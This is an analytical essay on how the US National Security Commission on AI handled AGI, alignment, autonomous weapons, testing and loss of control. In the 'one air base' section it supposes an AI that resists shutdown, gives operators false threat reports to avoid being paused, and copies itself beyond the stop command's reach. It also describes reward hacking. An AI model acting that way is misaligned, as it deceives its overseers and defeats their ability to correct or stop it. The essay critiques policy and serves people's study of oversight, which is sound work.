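GPT-3 was also an awkward example because it was evidence about generality as well as writing ability. OpenAI trained the model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Nobody had to label the text, since the correct answer was always the word that came next. A user could then type a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, and the model would usually translate it. Without retraining, the same model could answer trivia questions or do simple sums when given examples of those instead. The title of the GPT-3 paper,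 *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, refers to this ability to learn a task from a few examples.

GPT-3 had already begun to narrow two of the three differences between people and machines that the commissioners described. It learned without explicit labels and could use the same training for many different tasks, though its common sense was patchy. The commissioners cited the paper reporting these results twice in the same chapter. Yet a footnote on the limits of machine learning describes the technology as trained for narrow tasks and dependent on large amounts of labeled data, which was a fair description of most systems then in use but a poor one of GPT-3.

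In the second citation, the commissioners listed the model in a table of current applications, under "Natural Language Understanding", with answering questions, writing passages and generating computer code from spoken or written descriptions as examples. The footnote there also cites OpenAI's website. OpenAI's purpose was to build AGI, but the commissioners cited its research as progress in handling language and left AGI to the web articles.

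There is a decent defense of the commission's treatment of general AI. In January 2021, GPT-3 made things up, lost track of long arguments and failed at puzzles a child could solve. It could not act in the world or remember past conversations. A careful reader could conclude that it was a remarkable text generator that had little to do with general intelligence, and many AI researchers did. The commission also had to write for officials who might have heard of AGI only from films, and an alarming passage could have made them stop paying attention.

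That defense justifies the short passage better than it justifies the confident forecast. Only three months earlier, in the letter that opens the October 2020 report, NSCAI had described AI progress much more dramatically, and the signatories were evidently willing to speculate. The letter said that steady research "has become a step function in AI capabilities", meaning a sudden jump after a level stretch. Its first example was a text generator whose paragraphs read "as if written by a human". It also cited news about brain-computer chips as a sign of a coming "melding of human thought and machine power".

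If AI does advance in jumps, its average speed in the past is a poor guide to when the next jump will come. The commissioners' own premises therefore imply a wide range of possible dates for AGI, with some chance of an early one. They don't show that AGI was near in 2021, because a field that surprises people can also stall, as AI had done before. A government that took this range of dates seriously would want to know what signs to look for.

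In the introduction to the draft, though, NSCAI reassured readers that the AI revolution "is not a strategic surprise". The commissioners thought Americans could anticipate how research would turn into applications before facing the full consequences for national security. That may be true of drones and facial recognition, which often take years to go from a laboratory result to a working product, but it is harder to believe of abilities that a model has as soon as it is trained.

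If alignment is a hard research problem, it may take decades to solve, which is a reason to start early even if AGI is decades away. The commissioners reasoned the same way about building AGI, which they wanted the country to work toward even though they thought it was far off. Their late addition on value alignment applies this reasoning to safety.

### Where the words appear, and where they don't

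The first 20 pages of the January draft contain the introduction and nearly all of the background chapter, where a discussion of AI's long-term course would naturally go. The first 14 pages of the October 2020 report contain the opening letter and summaries of the recommendations on research and on defense and intelligence. The table shows how often common AGI risk terms appear in each set of pages.

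| Term | NSCAI, January 2021 draft, pages 1–20 | NSCAI, October 2020 report, pages 1–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence, or AGI | Once in the text, and in the titles of the two web articles | None |
| Superintelligence | None | None |
| Alignment | None | Once, in another sense |
| Existential risk | None | None |
| Catastrophic risk | None | None |

The word "alignment" appears only once, in the title of an annex that compares the commission's advice on responsible AI with existing ethics principles. There it refers to agreement between two sets of guidelines, not to the goals of AI systems, so a simple word search of the commission's papers can mislead.

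The idea could still appear in plainer terms, such as "control" or "disaster". "Control" appears many times in the draft's opening pages, where it refers to China's control of its population and of digital platforms, to export controls, or to command and control in disaster response. It never refers to people's control over an AI system. "Disaster" appears in a warning that defending against rivals who have AI without using AI is "an invitation to disaster", and in references to natural disasters.

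The report uses "risk" in more varied ways. NSCAI wrote that badly designed autonomous weapons could increase the risk of escalation, that reckless use by criminals and terrorists was becoming more likely, and that all AI systems need rigorous testing and safeguards. But the commissioners most emphasized the risk of going too slowly. They argued that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation", who might have to fight a modern enemy with old equipment. They also said that hurrying could be dangerous, because Americans might lose confidence in the benefits of AI.

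This argument makes good sense for narrow military AI. Soldiers without a working drone defense are in danger today, and a faulty system can be withdrawn and repaired. The argument applies poorly to AGI, because nobody could repair the worst outcome and people who move too fast could leave the risk to the next generation. The commissioners never said the argument applied to AGI, but they gave no separate account of the risks of general systems in these pages.

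Some of the October recommendations could have helped bring about general AI, though they don't use the term. NSCAI proposed long-term awards that would let leading researchers pursue big ideas "without prescribed outcomes", and team awards for bold projects. It also proposed a public contest, run by DARPA, to speed up "third wave" AI. In DARPA's scheme, first-wave systems follow rules written by experts, and second-wave systems learn statistically from data. Third-wave systems would understand context and adapt to new situations, which is much of what the January draft calls more general AI. The contest summary gives human-robot teams and human-AI collaboration as examples of defense uses that might follow, and sets no safety condition for entrants.

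The background chapter is similarly one-sided about the more distant future. Right after the passage on general AI, the commissioners wrote that the same lines of research could lead to AI that "empowers humanity in unprecedented ways". Their examples are real-time translation for obscure languages, better planning for pandemics, and drone footage that helps rescue workers navigate a building. A table of future benefits in science, education, space and healthcare follows, but there is no matching table of harms. The numbered chapters discuss harms, but mostly those from enemies, criminals and unreliable software.

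### How the forecast has aged

The commission's timescale was not unusual for 2021. AI100 (2021), the second report of a Stanford-based project that plans to assess the field every five years for at least a century, came out in September 2021, six months after the commission's final report. Its panel was made up of working AI researchers and scholars who study AI's influence on society, and they had no spending program to defend. They too thought that fully general AI was still far off. But they treated recent advances, including models that learn from unlabeled data, as real steps toward it, whereas the commissioners had classed GPT-3 as an advance in language. The Stanford panel gave its readers a better idea of which developments to watch.

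By late 2026, "decades away" looks badly wrong. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks they can complete on their own is growing rapidly. People can still dispute whether AGI has arrived under RAND Europe's definition, because it covers most economically useful cognitive work, which is much broader than software. But the January draft can be wrong even if AGI has not arrived, because it put the breakthroughs themselves decades in the future. Systems that learn from unlabeled text, move between subjects and carry out long software tasks on their own appeared in less than six years. By December 2025, RAND Europe had already written that AGI had moved "from speculation to the centre of political and strategic debate".

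## Which AI accidents did the report worry about?

The commissioners worried most about automated weapons that could start or worsen a war nobody wanted (chapter 4 of the final report) and about government AI that fails in conditions its users did not foresee (chapter 7). A separate set of guidelines, the "Key Considerations", discusses in more detail how AI comes to misbehave. The commission first published it in July 2020 and attached an updated version to the final report as an appendix.

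The commissioners limited themselves to accidents affecting national security. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief published four months after the final report, also warned of failures in cars, hospitals, power plants and financial markets.

### Weapons that choose their targets

In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners gave four judgments before they turned to the dangers:

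1. Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, provided a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
2. Existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that American autonomous weapons are safe, reliable and lawful.
3. There is little evidence that rivals have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

Their case for these weapons was partly humanitarian. The laws of war require armies to tell civilians from combatants, and people often get this wrong. The commissioners cited a study which found that US forces had misidentified their targets in about half of the incidents in Afghanistan where they caused civilian casualties. Software that recognizes targets more accurately could save lives.

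The commissioners did not think a person had to approve every step of an attack. Once a commander authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can carry it out alone, and the commander remains accountable. A weapon that spends a long time over a city may need new approval more often than one under the sea, where little changes and few people are around.

Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* argued that the commission should have looked harder at how unpredictable weapons might harm civilians, since the user of such a weapon does not choose a specific target. The criticism is fair, because a commander who authorizes attacks on any armored vehicle in a valley is accountable for choices the software has not yet made.

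The commissioners looked more closely at inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict starts or worsens though neither side chose it. They thought this could happen if a weapon fails to work as intended, if AI systems interact on the battlefield in ways nobody has tested, or if a person or machine misreads a signal. For instance, a routine exercise might look like preparation for an attack. Automation also speeds up war, so leaders have less time to call each other and stop the escalation.

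### Why the commission rejected a ban

The commissioners opposed a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons for practical and strategic reasons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. The commissioners doubted that anyone could write one clear enough to enforce without also restricting weapons the United States already had.

They also thought nobody could check compliance. A drone that picks its own targets can look like one that waits for an order, because the difference is in the code. Foreign inspectors would need to see that code at short notice, and few governments would allow it.

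Finally, they expected Russia and China to make empty promises, so the treaty would restrain only countries that obey international law. If America's allies signed and the United States did not, American and allied forces might also find it harder to fight together.

The point about verification is stronger than the one about empty promises, because the commissioners wanted Russia and China to make a promise about nuclear weapons that they admitted nobody could verify. The difference is that the United States already left nuclear launch decisions to the President, so it would lose nothing if Russia broke its word, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would make it give up weapons it wanted. The commissioners left room to regulate specific types of autonomous weapon once somebody found a way to verify an agreement.

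### The five recommendations

Instead of a ban, NSCAI recommended that the government:

1. "clearly and publicly affirm" its existing policy that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China;
2. discuss AI's impact on crisis stability in its existing Strategic Security Dialogue with Russia, and create "an equivalent meaningful dialogue with China";
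3. work with allies to develop "international standards of practice" for developing, testing and using AI-enabled and autonomous weapons;
4. "pursue technical means to verify compliance" with future arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons;
5. "fund research on technical means to prevent proliferation" of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

The commissioners wanted the nuclear pledge to appear in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, its periodic statement of nuclear policy, and hoped it would ease fears of a surprise American attack that relied on AI. They said the United States should organize international pressure on Russia and China if they refused to match it. The commissioners cited public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and said Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to make an equivalent commitment.

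The commissioners thought that a country would have less reason to automate its launch decisions if it believed its rivals had not automated theirs. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and even a promise that nobody can check can help in one. The commissioners called it a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is not quite right. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise does little.

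The pledge covers only the decision to launch. In a note, the commissioners said that AI should assist with early warning, launch detection and comparing different sensors, which might eliminate false alarms. It may well do that, but a president with a few minutes to decide depends on the warning system's reports, and keeping the final decision human does not protect against a convincing false one.

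China had resisted a formal security dialogue for nearly a decade, but the commissioners saw signs of new interest because Chinese experts had joined several unofficial talks on the safety of military AI. In official talks, American diplomats would stress the dangers of untested systems, and each side would explain where it feared that a conventional conflict might escalate. The countries might later negotiate an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that set rules for autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They could also agree to build in "automated escalation tripwires", which would prevent a system from escalating in specific situations unless a person intervened.

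For verification, the commissioners suggested that weapons could keep records of their operation for inspectors to authenticate and spot-check. To limit proliferation, they wanted features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon. They expected makeshift weapons built from commercial parts to be particularly hard to control.

Their precedent was the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorized arming of a nuclear weapon. The commissioners noted that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and were willing to consider sharing an AI equivalent with Russia and China to prevent "the proliferation or loss of control" of certain autonomous weapons. Here "loss of control" seems to mean mainly that a weapon falls into the wrong hands, although a note also mentions accidental escalation "by an AI system". The commissioners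 admitted that such a device might not exist for AI. It would have to make a rival's weapons safer without making them much more effective in combat.

### What the arms control experts thought

Several of these ideas match advice from outside the commission. On 24 November 2020, the Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit, organized an informal discussion between arms control experts and representatives of the commission. The experts feared that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, the fighting could become too fast for people to understand and lead to the unintended use of nuclear weapons. They asked for automated tripwires, talks with Russia and China, and human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2020) had also raised unintentional escalation and harmful accidents in a comment to the commission.

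In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) assessed the January draft for the Arms Control Association. Klare disliked the draft's "distinct Cold War character" and contrasted the commission's confidence in autonomous weapons with the doubts of human rights and arms control groups, but credited the commission with incorporating all of the experts' recommendations "in one form or another".

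That reading is generous, because the experts wanted people to control every decision involving nuclear weapons, while the commission's pledge covers only their use. The commission also reduced the tripwires to something that the United States, Russia and China "could" agree on in later talks. It did not recommend that the United States put tripwires in its own systems, which the country could do without waiting for anyone. Still, the commissioners were evidently willing to take up a warning about AI accidents when it concerned a danger they already recognized, war between great powers.

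### Justified confidence

Chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, covers a much wider range of systems, from software that sorts intelligence to software that helps fly aircraft. It takes its central term, "justified confidence", from an international engineering standard. Under that standard, people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

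The commissioners considered current AI "brittle", meaning it can fail abruptly at the limits of what it does well. Those limits are also hard to know in advance. They wrote that there is "less science" to explain why, when and how AI fails than to explain failures in other systems. Their recommendations fall into five areas.

| Area | What the government should do |
|---|---|
| Robust and reliable AI | Focus more research money on security and robustness. Consult experts from several fields to assess risks, improve documentation and design systems that limit the consequences of failure. |
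| Human-AI interaction and teaming | Pursue a sustained research initiative through the national security laboratories. Clarify human roles, design for good interaction and train staff continually. |
| Testing and evaluation | Have the Pentagon adapt its testing policies and capabilities to AI. Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology provide and regularly update standards, metrics and tools. |
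| Leadership | Appoint a full-time, senior official for responsible AI in every armed service and in every department or agency with a major security role. Create a standing body of experts in the National AI Initiative Office. |
| Accountability and governance | Extend existing accountability policies to the full life of an AI system. Let individuals raise concerns about irresponsible development, and set up comprehensive oversight and enforcement. |

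The recommendations on testing are the most ambitious. The commissioners thought that methods designed for older systems could not show whether AI would perform as intended, especially alongside people and other machines. They called for "an entirely new type" of testing, which would continue after a system enters service. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) quoted this passage.

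The commissioners warned that people working with machines trust them too much in some settings and too little in others. They wanted research on when a person and a machine should hand control to each other, and on how to keep people alert enough to act. They also found that only the Pentagon had a dedicated official for responsible AI. Staff at other security agencies typically did the job part-time, as volunteers.

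The report's section on accountability comes closest to a general concern about catastrophe. The commissioners wanted Congress and the public to see that the government could fix critical flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters". Agencies would need tools to monitor systems as they run and a review process for the most sensitive or high-risk ones.

### Unintended behavior and the off switch

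NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes two problems that AI safety researchers study. In reward hacking, a system satisfies its programmed goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. For example, a supply program that earns points for punctual deliveries might cancel every delivery that is running late. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which people tested a system and those in which they use it.

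*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), an extended version published a month after the final report, recommended that agencies decide which outcomes are unacceptable, set limits to prevent them, and have teams of testers push systems to break the rules. It also warned that AI systems that work well separately might behave unexpectedly together, including when some belong to allies or adversaries. Where feasible, a high-consequence system that fails should recover or switch to a safe mode with fewer functions.

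Both versions compare badly specified goals to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. The apprentice makes two mistakes: he gives the broom an incomplete instruction, and he doesn't learn the spell that stops it. The guidelines cover incomplete instructions at length but cover how to stop a system in much less detail.

Horvitz and colleagues recommended "explicit controls" for particular uses, the ability to change those controls, and policies on when a machine should hand control to a person. They also cautioned against treating a human operator as the safety mechanism, because operators often confirm a computer's results out of habit without checking them, and may freeze when they suddenly have to take over. But neither version tells agencies to give operators a reliable way to shut a system down.

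The idea was already familiar in the Pentagon. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reported that one of the Pentagon's advisory boards wanted military AI to have an off switch that could work automatically or by hand. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted the idea as part of "governable", one of its five principles for AI. Horvitz and colleagues name the other four principles (responsible, equitable, traceable and reliable) but not "governable".

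This was probably an oversight, since the commissioners praised the Pentagon's principles as a whole in chapter 4. But they also wrote the Key Considerations for other agencies, including the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and officials there would find no mention of the off switch in them.

### One air base, three accidents

Suppose an American air base uses AI to defend itself against drones and missiles. Three versions of this system illustrate how much the recommendations cover.

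An image classifier can fail on data unlike the data it was trained on. Suppose engineers train one on footage from a desert, and the unit using it then moves to a northern coast. In fog and snow, the software labels a rescue helicopter as an attack drone.

The commission's recommendations address this accident well. Documentation would describe the conditions in which engineers had tested the system, and they would test it again because of the move. The display would warn operators that the surroundings were unlike the training data, and monitoring would detect a rise in errors.

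These measures can still fail. Testers can only try conditions they think of, a classifier can be confident and wrong, and an operator with five seconds to decide may simply agree with it. If the base shot down the helicopter, it would be a terrible accident, but investigators could still study the records, withdraw the software and correct it.

**Two automated defenses can escalate against each other.** This time the classifier makes no mistakes, but a rival's base across a narrow strait also has an automated defense. The American system aims its radar at an approaching patrol plane. The rival's system treats this as the start of an attack and launches drones. The American system fires at them. Within a minute there are casualties on both sides, although each system has followed its rules.

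The advice in chapter 7 helps less here, because American engineers cannot test their system against the rival's actual software. They could run simulations, and Horvitz and colleagues recommended stress-testing interacting systems and studying them with game theory. Chapter 4 has better remedies. Talks might have revealed how each side interprets radar, an incidents agreement might have set a safe distance for patrols, and a tripwire could have prevented further fire after the first exchange until an officer approved it.

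All of these depend at least partly on the rival. Each commander may also fear that a pause will give the other side time to win. The commissioners wrote that a commander is clearly accountable for a well-designed system that carries out the commander's intent, but neither commander here intended a battle, so this does not settle who is to blame.

**A capable system could pursue the wrong goal and resist correction.** The base now installs a much more general system that plans patrols, orders supplies and writes its own software. Its designers reward it for reducing the number of successful attacks. More attacks succeed when operators pause the system, so it learns to prevent pauses. It reports false threats when operators are about to pause it, and copies itself onto supply computers that the stop command does not reach.

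Some of the recommendations could help at an early stage. A review of the system's objectives might show that the designers had given no weight to obeying operators. Testers might provoke the behavior in a simulation, interpretability research might make the system's reasoning visible, and a worried engineer would have somewhere to report the concern. The nuclear pledge would also prevent the system from having launch authority. The final report briefly calls for research on value alignment, which addresses the problem of a system having the wrong goal.

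The recommendations do not address a system that works against its operators. They depend on a system behaving in tests as it will in use, and on people being able to fix the faults they find. In chapter 7, NSCAI noted that monitoring tools need protection from "external espionage or tampering", but did not consider tampering by the system being monitored. NSCAI did not recommend in either chapter that agencies test whether a system resists shutdown, or plan for containing one that does. The guidelines also apply only to AI that the government builds or buys, so a company could lose control of a similar system in its own laboratory without breaking any of them.

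Horvitz and colleagues, who wrote the guidelines, knew the relevant research. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, and a 2018 report by Richard Danzig with "loss of control" in its title, which they used for its questions about assessing risk. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" has since appeared in a California law and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

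### Could the Pentagon move faster and test more?

The commissioners wanted the government to adopt AI quickly. In NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, they wrote that the country "must act now to field AI systems", and in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* they set the goal of an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025. Urgent adoption had already been one of their seven principles in 2019. Breaking Defense (2019) quoted them denying that they were "glorifying" AI warfare. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* treated speed as the final report's main message.

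They saw testing as a way to achieve this. They argued in chapter 7 that if AI often fails or behaves unpredictably, leaders will not adopt it, operators will not use it, Congress will not pay for it and the public will not support it. Commissioner Steve Chien called justified confidence "the critical issue" for widespread use, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI*. In the January draft, NSCAI borrowed "be quick, but don't hurry", a motto of the basketball coach John Wooden.

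This reasoning is sound for the classifier at the air base. Soldiers who have seen it fire at a helicopter will switch it off, and the months the unit saved on testing will be wasted. Over several years, better testing probably leads to faster adoption.

In the short term, work on one aim takes engineers and test ranges away from the other. The Pentagon was supposed to become AI-ready and develop a new type of testing in less than five years. The commissioners also seemed to contradict themselves about how much work remained. In chapter 4 they judged that existing procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons, but in chapter 7 they wrote that traditional testing could not provide the necessary assurance.

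They might have replied that procedures and tests are different, and in chapter 4 they did refer readers to chapter 7 for improvements in testing. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. But those officials need good test results to make a good decision.

The commissioners also did not say what should happen if a deadline comes before the evidence is ready. They left agencies to decide case by case how much confidence in a machine is enough. The responsible AI officials they proposed would run training, give expert advice, coordinate with other agencies and shape purchasing policy, but their listed duties do not include stopping a deployment. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a firmer rule. Developers of military AI would have to document its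 known failures and obtain certification before the government awards a contract, which would give testers a clear opportunity to reject a system.

In chapter 4, the commissioners predicted that if success in battle came to depend on AI, competition would pressure states to field "new and untested systems" and to favor designs that leave less time for human oversight. They applied this warning to Russia and China, but it applies equally to the Pentagon, which has a 2025 deadline and a report warning that it could fall behind.

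The report's case for testing also depends on people noticing failures. Users stop trusting a brittle classifier because it makes obvious mistakes, but a capable system with the wrong goal might perform very well for months. The better it performed, the sooner a hurried agency would give it more to do.

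## Who asked the commission to consider AGI risk, and what became of the advice?

In September 2020, five months before the final report came out, three organizations that study dangerous technologies asked the commission to take AGI seriously. One sentence of their 15-page comment was about AGI. The final report contains much of what they requested in the rest of the comment, though often because the commissioners already agreed with it. Two commissioners, Eric Horvitz and Jason Matheny, had worked on catastrophic or long-term risks for years before they joined.

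### What the three organizations wrote

The commission invited public comments in May 2020. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, followed on 30 September. The Future of Life Institute's warning about accidental escalation, mentioned earlier, comes from this document. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a think tank concerned with the gravest threats to humanity. The Future of Life Institute supports research and initiatives to protect life from new technologies. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, at the University of California, Berkeley, does technical research on making AI provably beneficial.

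The organizations began with the commission's focus on rivals, writing that "great power competition cannot be the sole focus" of American security thinking about AI. Their main evidence was COVID-19, which had by then killed more than 200,000 Americans. They praised the commission's papers on the pandemic but pointed out that its initial and interim reports had not mentioned epidemics. They also raised climate change, citing a Pentagon study of 79 military installations that found 60 faced recurrent flooding.

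The organizations wanted the United States to invest in AI and keep its commercial and military edge, but feared that pursuing an advantage could lead to "reckless innovation". Governments find it harder to assess a rival's software than its tanks, so each may assume the worst and arm accordingly. They also warned of inadvertent escalation, citing a RAND war game in which the speed of autonomous systems caused it.

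One sentence warns only that deploying AI too early could compromise safety, but its footnote cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus caution, wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution.

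Suppose one team's ability is 0.5 and the other's is 0.3. If both take every precaution, the stronger team wins and nothing goes wrong. But the weaker team can win by cutting its caution to 0.7, which creates a 30% chance of disaster. The stronger team can anticipate this and cut its own caution first. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, more hostility between them, and more knowledge of each other's progress can each make a disaster more likely. This finding is directly relevant to a plan to win a competition with China, but a commissioner would have had to look up the footnote to find it.

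The three organizations warned that AI in nuclear command systems, power grids and internet-connected devices might break down, interact badly with its surroundings, or fail through "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals". An objective function is the score that engineers set a system to maximize. The organizations suggested that agencies start with uses that reduce risk, such as software that spots odd behavior and alerts the staff. Both the warning and the suggestion apply to narrow AI.

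AGI comes up on page 13, in the 13th of 16 recommendations. The organizations wanted intelligence agencies to give emerging technologies more weight in their long-range forecasts. They complained that *Global Trends*, a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, had treated AI more as a jobs issue than a security issue. They wrote that the possible arrival of AGI "in coming years or decades warrants particular attention", given its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". By including "years", they differed from NSCAI, whose January draft put the breakthroughs "decades away". But they did not describe the risk, and they made no other request about AGI.

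The organizations made a stronger case in the text around their sentence on AGI than in the sentence itself. They reminded the commissioners that most analysts had failed to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union, and that AI had gone through booms and busts since 1956. They noted that new methods might remove AI's need for large sets of labeled data, which the commissioners still listed as a limitation four months later. They argued that because forecasts fail, the more fundamental task is to build institutions that can adjust. They also told the commissioners that this was one of the core duties Congress had given them, and quoted the item in the law on the evolution of AI and mechanisms for managing it. So well before the commission finished, it had a good written argument that its mandate reached beyond the AI of the day.

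### Why so little about AGI?

The organizations probably tailored their comment to the commissioners. Thirteen of its 44 footnotes cite the commission's own papers, and many of its requests extend the commissioners' earlier proposals. The source for AGI also seems chosen with them in mind. It is *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 magazine essay by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, rather than any of the technical research on alignment. Kissinger had written an article about AI in 2019 with Schmidt, the commission's chairman.

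The timing may have mattered too. By the autumn of 2020, the pandemic had shown Washington readers that an enormous danger need not come from a foreign army. That made it easy to argue for a broader idea of security, while mentioning AGI might have made the rest of the comment easier to dismiss. This is conjecture, but it fits a document that has a long paragraph of statistics on climate change and none on AGI.

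If it was a tactic, it had a drawback, because somebody who read the comment quickly would have concluded that people who worry about AGI mainly want better testing and more diplomacy. The commissioners could have accepted 15 of the 16 recommendations without mentioning AGI, so it is hard to accuse them of ignoring a clear warning, at least from this source.

### What the commission did with the requests

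The table compares the main requests with the final report, relying mostly on NSCAI's summaries of chapters 4 and 7. "Partly" means the commissioners recommended something weaker or different.

| Request | Outcome | What the final report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Look beyond great-power competition | Partly | Proposals to cooperate on climate change and disaster relief, within a strategy for competing with China |
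| Create senior AI posts on the National Security Council | Partly | A separate Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the Vice President |
| Issue an executive order on autonomous weapons | Absent | A judgment that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure safe and lawful use |
| Reward safety over speed in the Pentagon | Partly | Continuous testing and officials for responsible AI, alongside a 2025 deadline |
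| Hold talks on AI safety with allies and rivals | Adopted, for military AI | Talks with Russia and China, and common standards with allies |
| Keep people in control of highly destructive weapons | Partly | A pledge that only people will authorize the use of nuclear weapons |
| Define each system's use before building it | Partly | A suggestion to explore labels stating the task a system was designed and tested for |
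| Build safety standards into Pentagon purchasing | Partly | Federal standards for AI, and officials who help shape purchasing policy |
| Set up an expert body on AI ethics | Adopted | A standing body of experts to advise agencies as needed |
| Fund more research on AI safety | Adopted | More money for security, robustness and interpretability, and a call for research on value alignment |
| Train security staff in AI safety and ethics | Adopted | Ongoing training across each organization |
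| Test for rare but catastrophic failures | Partly | "Aggressive stress testing", and designs that limit the consequences of a failure |
| Give AGI particular attention in forecasts | Absent | A passage on AGI that calls for alignment research instead |

A match in the table doesn't show that the comment influenced the commission. The commissioners had already proposed the expert body in March 2020. The three organizations endorsed the idea and also asked for briefings twice a year and public recordings of the meetings. Their request for training likewise quotes the commission's interim report. The technical advice in NSCAI's chapter 7 draws on guidelines the commission published in July, two months before the comment arrived.

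Where the organizations disagreed with the commission, it mostly did not take their advice. In 2019 the commissioners had written that "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction". The organizations replied that the Pentagon should permit faster reviews only in "highly specific and atypical circumstances", and wanted outside inspectors to check its testing from time to time. But the commission faced internal pressure to speed up. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the members from business were "most frustrated by slow government progress".

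The organizations wanted the commissioners to ask the intelligence agencies to forecast AGI, but the commissioners did not. Between January and March 2021, however, they added an acknowledgment that AGI might be dangerous and a call for research on value alignment. The organizations had asked for safety research and for attention to AGI in separate recommendations, and had never proposed alignment research as the answer to AGI. On this point the commission's final text is more direct than the advice it received from specialists.

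Other outside groups pressed the commission about weapons. MuckRock's *The U.S. needs to “get AI right” — and fast — says government group* quotes Clare Conboy of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, who found "enough alarming content" in the commission's interim report to see where it was heading. The campaign, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, expected to meet commissioners that December. The arms control experts who met the commission's representatives a year later also focused on war, and asked for specific measures such as automated tripwires.

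In chapter 4, NSCAI reported that it had consulted civil society groups, universities and government agencies about autonomous weapons. The commissioners rejected the campaign's main demand but explained their reasons at length. Nobody in these exchanges made a comparably specific demand about AGI, such as a duty to report dangerous experiments or a plan for containing a system that escapes. The lack of such a demand may have made it easier for the commission to leave AGI out.

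### Danzig's warning about losing control

The three organizations also quoted Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. In 2018 he published *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority* with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had once led.

Danzig argued that superiority and security are different things. The United States seeks better technology than its rivals partly to deter them from attacking. But deterrence can't prevent accidents, because it works by influencing enemies who are deciding whether to attack. He expected new technologies to produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage" because they are complex, opaque and unfamiliar, and because they interact with each other. An emergent effect is something a system does that none of its parts would do alone.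 For example, two trading programs that each follow sensible rules can crash a market together.

Danzig thinks that staying ahead in a technological competition doesn't solve the problem and may leave a country in more danger than when it started. Rivals copy successful inventions, often with less money for safety and lower standards. If one of them has an accident with an engineered pathogen or self-spreading software, the damage may spread beyond its borders.

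Danzig was also skeptical of the usual reassurance that a human will remain "in the loop". People can't follow events that take milliseconds, and what they know about a situation increasingly comes from the machines they are supposed to supervise. Instead, he wanted militaries to expect and plan for failures, and governments to develop shared reporting systems and contingency plans, including with their opponents.

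"Loss of control" here covers laboratory leaks and computer viruses as well as AI systems that people can't correct or shut down. Danzig's argument doesn't depend on AGI, but it applies with more force to AGI. Engineers would understand such a system less well, and if it escaped control in one country, people everywhere might suffer.

The commission used Danzig's work narrowly, for the questions about risk in its extended guidelines. The talks with Russia and China also resemble what Danzig wanted, although arms control experts had been asking for similar things. Danzig's central claim, that pursuing superiority can increase the danger, had much less effect. In the January draft, the commission wrote that "Risk, however, is inescapable", then listed only the risks of failing to use AI.

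The commissioners could have answered Danzig that if rivals will build these systems whatever the United States does, American restraint won't prevent their accidents, and that a country that leads may have more influence over common standards. NSCAI made a similar argument in chapter 4, where it said the United States was "uniquely situated" to lead efforts to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons. That argument is reasonable for weapons that already exist in several countries, but weaker for a technology that nobody has built yet, because the leader's own progress may bring it into existence and show others how to copy it.

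### Two commissioners who had thought about the long term

Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, had a long public record on the subject. As president of the main American association of AI researchers, he organized a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Its members were mostly skeptical that machines would rapidly improve themselves beyond human ability, or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, so that fewer would surprise their makers.

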